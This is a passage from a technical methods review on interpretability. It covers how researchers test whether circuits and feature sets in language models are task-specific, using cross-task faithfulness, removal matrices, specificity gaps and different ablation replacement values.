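They also included Capital-Country, the reverse of the last task. The models were Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B and a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. For each task and model, Hanna and colleagues ranked the connections with EAP-IG on 500 examples and again used the 85% threshold. The circuits were small; averaged over the models, the one for agreement had 0.71% of all connections and the one for coloured objects had 3%.

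Most pairs of circuits shared few connections, with a median overlap of 0.11. Country-Capital and Capital-Country overlapped the most, at 0.43. Overlap among the circuits for IOI, entity tracking and coloured objects averaged 0.27, perhaps because all three tasks require the model to keep track of a described situation. But when Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by their patterns of overlap, the clusters mixed formal and functional tasks. Greater-Than was grouped with agreement, negative polarity and the wug test, while category naming was grouped with IOI, entity tracking and coloured objects.

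Cross-task faithfulness did separate the formal tasks from the functional ones. The median score was 0.11 when a circuit for one formal task was used to run another, and 0.14 between functional tasks. Between the two groups, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Hanna and colleagues then clustered the tasks by which circuits did well on them. The five formal tasks formed one cluster, the two tasks about capitals formed another, and the remaining functional tasks formed a third.

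The division was clearer in circuits built from whole heads and MLP blocks, or from neurons, than in circuits built from connections. For example, the sets of heads and blocks for agreement and negative polarity did relatively well on each other's tasks, on the wug test and on gendered pronouns. These sets contained about a quarter of the model's heads and blocks, so some of the increase in transfer may come from their size. But size alone doesn't explain why they did better on formal tasks than on functional ones.

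This is evidence of a difference between the groups, but the difference is modest for circuits made of connections. A typical formal circuit left the model with only about a tenth of its performance on another formal task. Hanna and colleagues say that the gap between the medians is not great, and that a threshold other than 85% could change the results. The type of answer may also explain part of the difference, because four of the five formal tasks require a choice between two grammatical words or word forms, while most of the functional ones require a particular name, object or colour. The formal circuits could share features for choosing between word forms without sharing a general mechanism for grammar. Adding a functional task that requires a two-way grammatical choice would help to separate these explanations.

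### When one task contains another

Predicting which sets should transfer is easier when one task is visibly part of another. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a small transformer with 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols, then found a set of neurons for each of ten operations. To find each set, they trained a *mask*, a list of which neurons to keep, to match the full model's output with as few neurons as possible, rather than ranking neurons by their estimated effects.

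Their score measures something different from Hanna and colleagues' score. It is

$$F = 1 - \mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{set}}, p_{\text{full}}),$$

where JSD is the normalised Jensen–Shannon divergence between the output probabilities of the set and those of the full model. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The table gives this score, averaged over all output tokens, with the share of strings that the set got entirely right in brackets. Each row is a set and each column is the task it had to perform. The letters show what the operation does to the string ABCD.

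| Set found for | Echo (ABCDD) | Copy (ABCD) | Repeat (ABCDABCD) | Reverse (DCBA) | Swap (DBCA) | Shift (BCDA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | 0.96 (93%) | 0.89 (83%) | 0.46 (0%) | 0.39 (1%) | 0.57 (8%) | 0.34 (0%) |
| Copy | 0.74 (0%) | 0.94 (99%) | 0.45 (0%) | 0.45 (10%) | 0.64 (16%) | 0.38 (1%) |
| Repeat | 0.83 (6%) | 0.92 (90%) | 0.95 (86%) | 0.43 (12%) | 0.64 (21%) | 0.45 (1%) |
| Reverse | 0.30 (0%) | 0.36 (0%) | 0.18 (0%) | 0.96 (96%) | 0.53 (1%) | 0.48 (0%) |
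| Swap | 0.71 (0%) | 0.88 (65%) | 0.44 (0%) | 0.72 (27%) | 0.95 (94%) | 0.61 (7%) |
| Shift | 0.54 (0%) | 0.66 (16%) | 0.32 (0%) | 0.39 (0%) | 0.43 (0%) | 0.95 (95%) |

The asymmetry is what one would expect if repeating a string involves copying it. The set for repeating copies 90% of strings correctly, while the set for copying never repeats one correctly. (In principle it could, by copying twice.)

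The scores are hard to interpret without the accuracies. The swap set scores 0.71 on echoing but gets no string right. This formula has no empty-set baseline, so a set can score well above 0 without being able to do any of the task. Comparing the 0.71 here with the 0.61 from GPT-2 small would be a mistake.

Tasks with similar answers also inflate the score. Swapping changes only the first and last symbols, so a set that copies the string regardless of the instruction still gets all the middle symbols right. Mondorf and colleagues rescored the sets at only the positions where the two operations require different tokens. The copy set's score on swapping fell from 0.64 to 0.01, which suggests that it was still copying. The repeat set's score on copying rose from 0.92 to 1.00. With the repeat set, the model stopped after one copy, where repeating would have continued, so it followed the instruction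 to copy. The replacement values may have contributed to the copy set's low score, because Mondorf and colleagues replaced everything outside that set with averages from *copying* prompts, which could themselves have pushed the model towards copying.

The same check is useful in language models. If the feature set for task A does well on task B, researchers should look at prompts where A's mechanism would give the wrong answer to B, because the set may be succeeding on B by doing A.

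The operations on two strings show that set size explains only part of the transfer. Appending outputs the first string and then the second, and prepending outputs them in the opposite order. The two largest sets were those for appending, with 34% of neurons, and prepending, with 39%. The prepend set scored 0.86 on appending, 0.86 on removing the first string, and 0.94 on removing the second. The append set was nearly as large but scored only 0.36 on prepending, 0.16 on removing the first string, and 0.80 on removing the second.

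### Why overlap is not a substitute

Overlap takes less compute to calculate than cross-task faithfulness, and Hanna and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between the two across the task pairs in GPT-2 small. But a specificity claim is usually about one feature set, and overlap can be badly misleading for a single pair of tasks.

Overlap counts every shared part equally, but a few parts can be essential to a mechanism. Hanna and colleagues give the example of an IOI circuit that has 90% of the nodes (heads and MLP blocks) but a faithfulness of 0%. If all the information about the answer has to pass through one missing part, the other parts cannot make up for it. Conversely, two sets with few members in common may share the ones that matter most.

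Overlap also gives only one number for each pair of tasks, so it can't show whether one circuit does better on the other's task than the reverse. The circuits for category naming and Capital-Country had a node overlap of 0.58, but one did three times as well on the other's task as the other did on its task. *Recall*, the share of one circuit's members that the other also contains, could address this because it depends on direction. Hanna and colleagues tried it in GPT-2 small, but it did not reproduce the pattern of cross-task faithfulness. In their five larger models, too, recall mostly reflected circuit size, because large circuits contained much of the small ones, whatever the tasks were.

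The string-editing model has a particularly clear counterexample. By both of Mondorf and colleagues' measures, the copy set overlaps more with the reverse set than with the repeat set. The shared neurons make up 0.34 of the combined total for copy and reverse, and 0.27 for copy and repeat. As a share of the smaller set, the figures are 0.57 and 0.42. Yet the model copies no strings correctly when only the reverse set is kept, and copies 90% correctly when only the repeat set is kept. Mondorf and colleagues describe the copy set as largely embedded in the others, but it is embedded about equally in them whether or not they can copy strings.

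A better overlap measure would weight each part by its effect on the task. Hanna and colleagues considered several such measures, including the cosine similarity between two tasks' lists of effects, but in pilot experiments these gave nearly the same value for every pair of circuits. They suspect this happened because EAP-IG's estimates rank connections by importance better than they measure the size of each effect. Cross-task faithfulness avoids this problem because it measures the result of keeping the whole set, so important features count for more without being assigned weights.

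### What keeping the set can and cannot show

*D06 — Cross-Task Transfer* treats low transfer as confirmation that a circuit is specialised, and a relative score below 20% as a sign that the two tasks use distinct circuits. Neither conclusion follows, because a set can be necessary without being sufficient. Suppose an early feature X detects the plural subject, and a later feature Y uses X to favour plural verbs. Set A contains X but not Y. When researchers keep only set A, Y takes its value from the singular prompt, so the model answers *is* and the score is 0. But ablating X alone would also make the model answer *is*, so agreement depends completely on a feature in set A.

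Something like this probably happens in real models. In all five models that Hanna and colleagues studied, every circuit contained all the MLP blocks, and most of the connections common to all circuits ran between MLP blocks. They call this an "MLP backbone" and think the model needs it to function. Yet the median cross-task scores were between 0.01 and 0.14. By the 20% rule, most pairs of tasks would have distinct circuits, even though all the circuits contain the same MLP blocks.

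Mondorf and colleagues also found that two sets can contribute to a task together even if the model does poorly with either one alone. They combined sets by taking the *union*, which keeps every neuron that is in either set. The model echoed 6% of strings correctly with only the repeat set and none with only the reverse set, but 78% with their union. On shifting, it scored 7% with the swap set, 0% with the reverse set, and 33% with their union. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the second set moves the model's activations towards a state from which it can do the new task.

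Larger sets tend to transfer better, but adding features can make a set worse. The model reverses 96% of strings correctly when only the reverse set is kept, but only 10% when the repeat set is kept as well. The repeat neurons may interfere, and the neurons outside the two sets are now fixed at their averages from repeating instead of reversing.

The test also barely detects features whose activations are the same on the clean and counterfactual prompts, because overwriting them with counterfactual values changes nothing. In the agreement task, features that recognise English noun phrases keep working whether or not they are in the set. A set containing only such features would score about 0, even if the model could not produce a sensible verb without them.

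A set's cross-task faithfulness score can rise because the set contains features that help with B, and it can rise further if the set leaves out features that work against the right answer. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that a high score therefore does not mean that set A includes everything relevant to B. A set that contained only features that work against the right answer could score below 0, even though ablating it would change the model's performance on B.

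A high score is more informative, provided the set is small and a control set of the same size scores much lower. It shows that set A carries enough of the information distinguishing B's clean prompts from their counterfactuals to produce the right answers. It doesn't show that the model normally depends on set A for B. The model might have other features that do the same job, as with the backup heads in IOI, and it could then still perform B without set A. To find out whether the model needs set A for B, researchers have to ablate the set and leave everything else in place.

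## Removing the feature set and running another task

The opposite test is to ablate set A and measure how much performance the model loses on task A and on every other task. This tests specificity more directly than keeping only set A, because specificity is about which tasks depend on the set.

### The removal matrix

In the earlier example of the capitals set and verb agreement, researchers now overwrite only the features in set A and let the model compute everything else as usual. The *removal effect* expresses the loss on the same scale as faithfulness:

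$$R(A \text{ on } B) = \frac{m_B(\text{full model}) - m_B(\text{without set } A)}{m_B(\text{full model}) - m_B(\text{empty})}.$$

The metric was 0.60 for the full model and −0.50 with everything overwritten. If it falls to 0.05 without set A, the removal effect is 0.55/1.10 = 0.50. Some studies report the drop in accuracy instead, in percentage points or as a share of the model's normal accuracy.

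Researchers remove each task's feature set in turn and run all the tasks each time. The results form a matrix with one row per set and one column per task, and the diagonal holds each set's effect on its own task. The diagonal alone can't show that a set is specific to a task. For example, Hoang and colleagues ablated the latents they had selected for each task, and accuracy on that task fell in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type. They call the latents' contribution specific because ablating the same number of similarly active latents did less damage, but another task might depend on the selected latents just as much.

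Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, give a small matrix for three tasks in Gemma-2-2B. The model had to state a country's capital, currency or language, translate an English word, or transform a verb, for instance into its past tense. They linked SAE latents in neighbouring layers whose activations rose and fell together over the prompt, and picked out groups that stood for a concept such as China or a relation such as "capital of". Then they set those groups to zero. The intact model got every answer right, so the losses in percentage points are:

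| Set removed | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Word translation | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Verb transformation | 27 | 36 | 37 |

Each row shows how removing one feature set affects all three tasks, so a set's row shows whether it is specific to one task. The bottom row shows that removing the verb set hurts translation almost as much as verb transformation, so the verb set is clearly not specific. The last column shows which sets verb transformation depends on. It loses 37 points without the verb set and nothing without either of the others. This can look like strong evidence that the verb set is specific, but the column doesn't include the set's effect on other tasks.

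The diagonal in this matrix is lower than it would normally be because Deng and colleagues left out prompts that overlapped with the concept and relation they had removed. The 0 for country facts therefore measures the damage to *other* country facts. When they ablated the China group on a prompt about China's capital, the model's top answer changed from Beijing to Madrid. Before the test, they had also discarded every latent that fires on more than 1% of ordinary text. In preliminary experiments, ablating such latents made the output incoherent. A set without them is more likely to look specific, but it leaves out features that the task may need.

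### The specificity gap

Li and Subramani summarise each column in one number. Write $\Delta_A^B$ for the accuracy lost on task A when researchers ablate the set for task B, and $T$ for the number of tasks. The *specificity gap* is

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B,$$

the loss on A from removing its own set, minus the mean loss on A from removing the other tasks' sets. The corresponding number for a row swaps the two indices in the sum, so it subtracts the mean loss that set A causes on the other tasks. For the matrix above, the two give very different results:

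| Task | Gap by column (one task, many sets) | Gap by row (one set, many tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Country facts | −13.5 | −3.5 |
| Word translation | −4.5 | 17 |
| Verb transformation | 37 | 5.5 |
| Mean | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The translation set harms only translation, but its gap by column is negative because the verb set harms translation more. The verb set harms every task, but has the highest gap by column. Over a full matrix, the mean gap is always the same by row and by column, since both are the average diagonal cell minus the average of all the other cells. The gap for a single task can differ between the two.

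Results within a column are easier to compare fairly in one respect, because they share the same prompts, metric and starting accuracy. Along a row, the tasks differ, and a fragile task may lose more accuracy than a robust one whichever features researchers remove. However, the sets compared in a column may differ greatly in size, while a row concerns a single set. Since the claim that set A is specific to task A is about a row, a researcher who makes it should report that row, with each loss expressed as a share of what the task could lose. The specificity gap is a useful addition because it shows whether the loss on task A depends on which set is removed.

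### Removing features until the source task fails

Rows are also hard to compare if some sets matter much more for their own tasks than others do. Suppose removing one set reduces the model's accuracy by 95% of its original value on the set's own task and by 25% on an unrelated task, while removing a second set reduces it by 20% and 5%. The second set affects the unrelated task less only because its effects are smaller overall.

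In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) solve this by holding the damage to the source task constant. They studied Gemma-1 2B, an earlier Google model, on tasks it has to infer from examples. After "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", for instance, it should answer "slow". The 23 tasks include antonyms, verb forms, six kinds of translation, facts about people and places, and picking an item from a list.

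For each task, they estimated the effect of SAE latents on the log-probability of the answers. They treated a latent as a separate feature for each kind of token, such as the arrows, the words before them, and the answers, and summed its effects over all tokens of that kind. All the prompts have the same layout, so "this latent on arrows" exists in every task, and they could remove one task's features while the model did another. They then set features to zero, starting with the most important, until faithfulness on the source task dropped to 0.3. If $S_n^A$ is the set of the top $n$ features for task A, the size of the set is

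$$n_A = \min\{n : R(S_n^A \text{ on } A) \ge 0.7\}.$$

Finally, they measured how far faithfulness fell on each of the other tasks when the same features were missing.

Removing the feature set mostly harmed the source task. The exceptions were closely related pairs, such as two translation tasks, or naming the language of a person and naming the language of a place. These exceptions make the result more credible because they show that the test can detect features that tasks share. When Kharlapenko and colleagues amplified single latents instead of removing them, they also found a latent shared by several translation tasks, and they suggest that the model encodes the particular language separately. The English-to-French features are probably better described as partly specific to translation.

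Holding the loss on the source task constant makes every diagonal cell about 0.7. In every row, a removal effect of 0.1 on another task is then about a seventh of the damage to the source task. This also guarantees that each set matters for its own task.

However, the rule makes the sets unequal in size. If a model has several ways of doing a task, researchers have to remove more features before it fails, and each additional feature may also serve other tasks. Kharlapenko and colleagues had to remove several hundred features to seriously impair performance, whereas Marks and colleagues needed only tens in their smaller models. Kharlapenko and colleagues often saw several competing features for the same job, which may explain the difference. A sensible report would therefore give $n_A$ for each task and show how the losses on other tasks grow as $n$ increases, since 0.7 is an arbitrary place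 to stop.

### What a search in later layers leaves out

Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for features only in layers 10 to 17 of the model's 18 layers. They chose these layers because earlier ones mostly process individual tokens rather than the task, and because the estimated effects of features correlated poorly with the true effects before about layer 6.

Both are good reasons for leaving early layers out of a search for task features, but leaving them out limits the conclusion. Any features in the first half of the model that many tasks need were never candidates for removal. The model may use shared early features to recognise words and read the examples, and only then use separate features for antonyms and translations. The test would give the same result in that case. It shows that the later part of the mechanism is largely specific to each task or family of tasks, but it doesn't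 show whether the whole mechanism is.

Deng and colleagues found something like this division in Gemma-2-2B. Eight of their ten groups of country features began in the first layer, while the groups for relations such as "capital of" were mostly in the last quarter to half of the network. The main group for China was the same whether the prompt concerned its capital or its currency. A search over all layers for features used to name capitals could therefore include some that the model also uses to name currencies. The number depends on how researchers combine prompts, because the China features matter only when the prompt is about China.

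Kharlapenko and colleagues found that subtracting the directions of single latents at the arrows had much less specific effects than amplifying them. Even latents that were not specific to any task did substantial damage when subtracted. As they acknowledge, subtracting a direction can push the activation far beyond zero, so the result does not carry over directly to ablation. It is still a reason for caution about removal, because a latent that looks specific when amplified can look much less so when subtracted.

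### Sets of fixed size in five models

Li and Subramani fixed the selection rule instead of the damage. For every task, they ablated the consensus set described earlier, with $K = 10\%$ and $P = 50\%$. These are the specificity gaps in percentage points, averaged over six tasks:

| Units | Ranking method | Mean over five models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | −0.6 and 2.7 |
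| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | −1.0 and 13.7 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 19.9 and 43.5 |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 17.5 and 36.7 |

For heads and MLP blocks, the mean gap of 5.4 under RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of 13.1 and 13.7, while the other three were within about a point of zero. The evidence is weak even in the Gemma models, because removing a task's own set lowered accuracy by only 8 to 11% of its normal level more than removing a random set of the same size did.

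Neurons were much more specific in every model and under both methods, but the gap shrank as the sets grew. When Li and Subramani took the top 30% of neurons for each prompt instead of the top 10%, the gap fell to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and 14.8 under RelP. Reporting only a small set could therefore give quite a different impression of the same task than reporting only a large one.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 46 tasks and six models. Removing the neurons most selective for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, and on reasoning tasks by less than 0.5%. These neurons are specific to language relative to reasoning, but not to a single language task.

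For SAE latents, Li and Subramani used only Gemma-2-2B, and they expressed each loss as a share of the task's baseline accuracy. The mean gap was 28.3% for latents, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and MLP blocks. Two of the six tasks, IOI and Boolean Logic, contributed almost nothing to these means because removing their own sets barely affected them. The gap for latents must therefore have averaged about 42% across the other four tasks.

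These four tasks show that the latents matter most to their own task but are far from exclusive to it. When a task's own set was removed, the model lost all of its accuracy on addition and 55 to 72% on CopyColors and the two ARC tasks. Removing another task's set still lowered accuracy on the four tasks by 26 to 31% on average. These losses are more serious than they look for multiple-choice questions, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If each question has four options, a model that only guessed would lose 75% of its usual accuracy on CopyColors, about 70% on ARC Easy and 56% on ARC Challenge. So on the multiple-choice tasks, removing a task's own set probably left the model close to guessing, and removing another task's set caused roughly a third to a half of the loss that guessing would.

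The two ARC tasks come from the same benchmark, so removing the feature set for either one should also hurt performance on the other. That explains some of the collateral damage, but not the damage to addition, which isn't closely related to any of the other five tasks. A single large set that harms every task might account for much of the damage to addition, since that figure is an average over five sets. The rows of the matrix would show whether there is such a set.

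### Splitting two sets into shared and exclusive parts

If two sets overlap, the matrix doesn't show whether a loss comes from the members they have in common. Li and Subramani therefore divided the sets for each pair of tasks into three parts and removed each part separately:

| Part | Members | Expected result if the sets contain specific mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Shared core | In both sets | Both tasks may suffer |
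| A-only | In A's set but not B's | A suffers much more than B |
| B-only | In B's set but not A's | A suffers little |

Removing the B-only part is a useful check. If performance on task A then drops sharply, either the search for A's set missed something task A depends on, or removing that many components harms the model regardless of which ones they are.

They did this for heads and MLP blocks and kept only those that ranked in the top 10% on every selection prompt. With neurons, the shared core would have been nearly empty. Removing the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the A-only part usually harmed the other tasks at least as much as task A. Addition was the exception, as removing its A-only part eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. On IOI, CopyColors and Boolean Logic, removing the A-only part damaged its own task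 hardly more than removing random components did.

Li and Subramani suggest that the exclusive components may be noise from the ranking method, or may help with the task without being enough to support it alone. The result for addition shows that components as large as an MLP block can matter much more for one task than for others. The average gap of 0.7 points doesn't reflect this, because the effect for addition appears only after researchers remove the components its set shares with other tasks' sets.

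The three parts can differ greatly in size, which complicates comparison. Under the looser rule that a component must rank highly on half of the prompts, the shared cores in Gemma-2-2B had about 20 components and the exclusive parts had only two to four. In Llama-3.2-3B, the three parts were about equally large. A fair test therefore compares each part with random components of the same number and kind.

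### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that their circuits are strongly task-specific. Li and Subramani conclude that controlling a model through circuits is not a precise intervention. The two studies differ in almost every part of the design:

| | Kharlapenko and colleagues | Li and Subramani |
|---|---|---|
| Units | SAE latents, separated by kind of token | Heads and MLP blocks, neurons, SAE latents |
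| Layers | 10 to 17 of 18 | All |
| Amount removed | Enough to cut faithfulness on the source task to 0.3 | Whatever the selection rule returns |
| Measure | Log-probability of the answers | Accuracy |
| Tasks | 23, all with the same prompt layout | Six, with several layouts |
| Comparison | One set on many tasks | One task under many sets |

Much of the disagreement comes from testing different kinds of components. The strongest negative result is for attention heads and MLP blocks, which Kharlapenko and colleagues did not test. For SAE latents, both studies found that removing a set harms its own task more than other tasks, and they differ only in how much it harms the others. Both studies set the removed features to zero, so the replacement value does not explain that difference.

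The amount removed probably explains part of this result. Once performance on a task has fallen to chance, removing more features cannot harm that task further but can still harm others. Three of the four affected tasks in Gemma-2-2B were probably near chance, and addition had certainly reached it. Stopping at a removal effect of 0.7 avoids this problem. The gap also shrinks for larger neuron sets, which fits this explanation.

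The choice of layers is another likely cause, because a search over the whole model can pick up early features that many tasks need. The difference in measures probably has the opposite effect. Accuracy changes only when the right answer is no longer ranked first, while log-probability also reflects smaller drops, so Kharlapenko and colleagues were, if anything, more likely to notice slight damage to other tasks.

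The shared layout of their prompts should also have made specificity harder to achieve, since a feature that detects arrows would be useful in all 23 tasks. Such features could enter the sets if they were active in the later layers, because they measured each latent's effect against zero and not against a counterfactual prompt. The damage still stayed mostly on the source task, which is fairly good evidence that the most important late features are not general ones for processing the format.

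One experiment could separate these causes. Using a single model and set of tasks, researchers would remove latents in order of importance and plot the loss on other tasks against the loss on the source task. They would do this once with latents from all layers and once with only those from later layers. If the curves for the later layers stay flat for longer, the difference comes from the early layers. If both sets of curves stay flat until the source task has nearly failed and then rise, the difference comes from removing too many latents.

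### Combining removal with the keep-only test

A removal effect and a cross-task faithfulness score for the same set and task can disagree, and the disagreement is informative. If set A and the rest of the model simply add their contributions to task B, their faithfulness scores sum to 1. The removal effect is 1 minus the score of the rest, so in this case

$$R(A \text{ on } B) = F(A \text{ on } B).$$

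In the running example, keeping only set A gave 0.20 and removing it gave 0.50. Some of set A's contribution to agreement must therefore depend on features outside the set.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes such combinations as logic gates. Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit is an AND gate when the output needs both parts. Keeping only one part then gives a faithfulness score of 0, and removing it gives a removal effect of 1. The circuit is an OR gate when either part is enough, and the scores are reversed. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes a share of the output, and the two scores are equal. A removal effect well above the faithfulness score therefore suggests that B depends on the set together with other features, and one well below it suggests that other features can replace the set in B.

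For a clear pass or fail on each test, there are four combinations:

| Only set A kept | Set A removed | Relation between set A and task B | Is set A specific to A relative to B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B works | B fails | Sufficient and necessary | No, because B depends on it and needs little else |
| B fails | B fails | Necessary but not sufficient | No, because B depends on it along with other features |
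| B works | B works | Sufficient but not necessary | Yes for dependence, but the set can also do B |
| B fails | B works | Neither | Yes, if task A itself depends on the set |

The second row is the case where a low keep-only score can be mistaken for specificity, and it is common. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, removing just the 20 most important connections cut faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models tested. Yet the circuits that could do the task on their own were often large. If another task also needed those 20 connections, running it with only those connections would probably not reveal this, but removing them would.

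When task A's feature set is sufficient but not necessary for task B, whether it counts as specific to A depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to disable A can ablate the set without harming B. But it would be wrong to say the set serves A alone, because it carries enough information to do B as well. The model may even normally use the set for B and have a backup, as it does for the IOI task. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) points out that when circuits are redundant, a part of the model may affect the behaviour only after researchers have ablated the primary circuit.

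Redundancy is also possible in the last row. Suppose the model can do B if set A and some feature C are both present, or if a separate feature D is present. Keeping only set A fails because C and D are missing, and removing set A does no harm because D remains. Neither test detects that the model can use set A for B. To check for this, researchers can first remove part of B's own set, so that B is weakened but still works, and then remove set A as well. If removing set A now harms B much more than it did in the intact model, the model had been using a substitute for set A, and the set is less specific than the removal matrix suggested.

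## What replaces the removed activations and where the scale starts

An ablated feature still needs some value, because later layers take it as input. Researchers can replace it with zero, an average or the feature's value on another prompt, and this choice can change the result for the same feature set. The result can also change with the choice of empty-set baseline, which is the zero point of the scale used to report it. In a cross-task comparison, these choices may affect the source task and the test task differently, so they can create or hide a difference between the tasks.

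### What each replacement removes and adds

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the model. *Deletion* removes information that the original value carried about the prompt, and only harm from deletion shows that the model needed the feature. *Spoofing* inserts new information, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or contradict the information in other features.

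Suppose that a neuron's activation is 7 when the subject is plural and 3 when it is singular. On "The keys on the cabinet", researchers could replace the 7 with any of these:

| Replacement | New value | What it removes | What it may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything, including what all agreement prompts have in common | A value that no agreement prompt produces |
| Mean over agreement prompts, half of them plural | 5 | Whether the subject is plural | A compromise that no single prompt produces |
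| Value on the counterfactual prompt | 3 | The difference between "keys" and "key" | A false signal that the subject is singular |
| Optimal constant | Found by training | Whether the subject is plural | As little harm as any constant can do |

Setting activations to zero is the most disruptive choice for heads, MLP blocks and many neurons. Hanna and colleagues point out that these components' activations are seldom zero, so a drop in performance may only show that the model is in an unfamiliar state. Since that can affect any task, zeroing tends to make a feature set look less specific than it is. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well when the removed ones were set to zero than when they were set to their mean activations.

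The objection is weaker for SAE latents, since most are zero on most text, but zero isn't always neutral for them either. If the model represents a singular subject partly by leaving a "plural" latent off, zeroing that latent when the subject is plural gives it its counterfactual value.

If the mean comes from the test task's own prompts, ablation does not change a feature that has the same value on every agreement prompt, even if the model cannot produce a verb without it. The feature set can then look more specific than it is. The prompts also need equal numbers of singular and plural subjects. If three quarters of the subjects were plural, the neuron's mean would be 6, and the ablated neuron would still favour plural verbs.

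Counterfactual values keep even more because they remove only what differs between the two prompts. They can therefore hide a set's general contribution to a task. Ordinary paragraphs have no natural counterfactual, so a comparison that includes general text has to use zeros or means.

This method is sometimes called "resample ablation". Li and Janson use that term only for replacing activations with values from an unrelated prompt of the same task, which can insert much more conflicting information.

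*Optimal ablation*, the method that Li and Janson propose, replaces the activation with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}\; \mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a)),\, M(x)\big).$$

Here $M(x)$ is the full model's output on a prompt from task B, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's output is from it. Li and Janson find the constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent. Because the constant is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about which prompt the model is processing. If another constant, or values drawn at random from the task, cause more damage than this one, the extra damage must therefore come from spoofing.

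By this measure, spoofing accounts for most of the damage in ordinary ablations. Li and Janson ablated heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zeroing, 18% as much as resampling, 33% as much as using a mean, and 89% as much as using counterfactual values. Counterfactual values also ranked the components most similarly to optimal ablation.

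Optimal ablation has its own problems in a specificity test. Each combination of feature set and test task needs its own training run, and a larger set has more constants that training can adjust to compensate for the removed activations. A large set could look less important than a small one for this reason alone. Researchers should at least fit the constants on prompts they don't use for scoring.

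### Whose averages to use

In a test on one task, the mean or counterfactual usually comes from that task. In a cross-task test, researchers can take it from the source task, the test task or general text.

Replacing activations with their means from the source task can insert that task's content into the test task. Suppose the set for naming a capital's country contains a latent that promotes country names. Its average activation is 5 on prompts like "Tirana, the capital of", and it is 0 on every agreement prompt. If researchers set it to its source-task mean on "The keys on the cabinet", they raise it from 0 to 5 instead of removing it, and the model may now favour a country name over a verb. If the agreement metric falls from 0.60 to 0.20 on the earlier scale, where the empty-set baseline was −0.50, the removal effect is 0.40/1.10 = 0.36. If they had used zero or a mean from agreement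 prompts, the latent would have stayed at 0 and the effect would have been 0.

This error makes the set look less specific in a removal test but more specific in a keep-only test. If researchers keep only the capitals set and fix all other features at their averages from capitals prompts, most of the model is in a state suited to naming countries, so it will probably do badly on agreement whatever the set contains. The same problem may have lowered the copy set's score in the string-editing experiments. Per-position means are even less suitable, because the third word of a capitals prompt has no particular relation to the third word of an agreement prompt.

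Values from the test task avoid this. When Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with means, they averaged the activation at each position over the test task's counterfactual prompts. Their test therefore measures whether a task needs the information that varies among its own prompts.

Replacing activations with their mean over general text tests something broader, because it also removes what distinguishes a task's prompts from ordinary writing, such as their format. An advantage is that this mean is the same for every task in the matrix. It is close to zero for a rarely active latent. For example, a latent that is active on 1% of tokens, with an average activation of 5 when active, has a mean of 0.05. For a neuron that is always active, using the mean preserves its usual level.

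It makes sense to run the removal test twice, replacing the set's activations once with their means on the test task and once with their means on general text. If removing the set harms another task only with the general-text means, that task probably needs something from the set that is the same on all its prompts.

### How much the choice changes the result

The warning that faithfulness scores are fragile comes mainly from Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, who retested three published circuits in small models in 2024. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small had a published score of 87%, measured by ablating the heads outside it. When they ablated the connections outside it instead, the score rose to nearly 150%. The score also rose when they averaged over more prompts to get each mean activation, and they reproduced the 87% only by using about four prompts per mean. They suspect that such noisy means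 push the model towards particular wrong names. For a circuit that completes the documentation of a computer function, replacing the removed activations with means instead of values from other prompts raised the score greatly.

Those were keep-only tests on single tasks. Li and Subramani more recently compared zero and mean ablation for removal across tasks, with more reassuring results. They correlated the accuracy losses from the two ablations across 180 combinations of model, removed set and test task. With their usual selection rule ($K = 10\%$, $P = 50\%$), the correlation was 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks under both ranking methods. For neurons it was 0.86 under EAP-IG and 0.80 under RelP.

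A high correlation shows that the same removals tend to be harmful under both methods, but it doesn't show that the losses are equally large. The average specificity gaps, in percentage points, were all larger with means:

| Units | Ranking method | Gap with zeros | Gap with means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
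| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The contrast between large components and neurons clearly remains. But for neurons chosen by EAP-IG in Llama-3.2-3B, the gap rose from 19.9 to 32.2 points, so the replacement value can greatly affect the result for an individual model. The larger gaps are to be expected if zeroing does some damage to every task.

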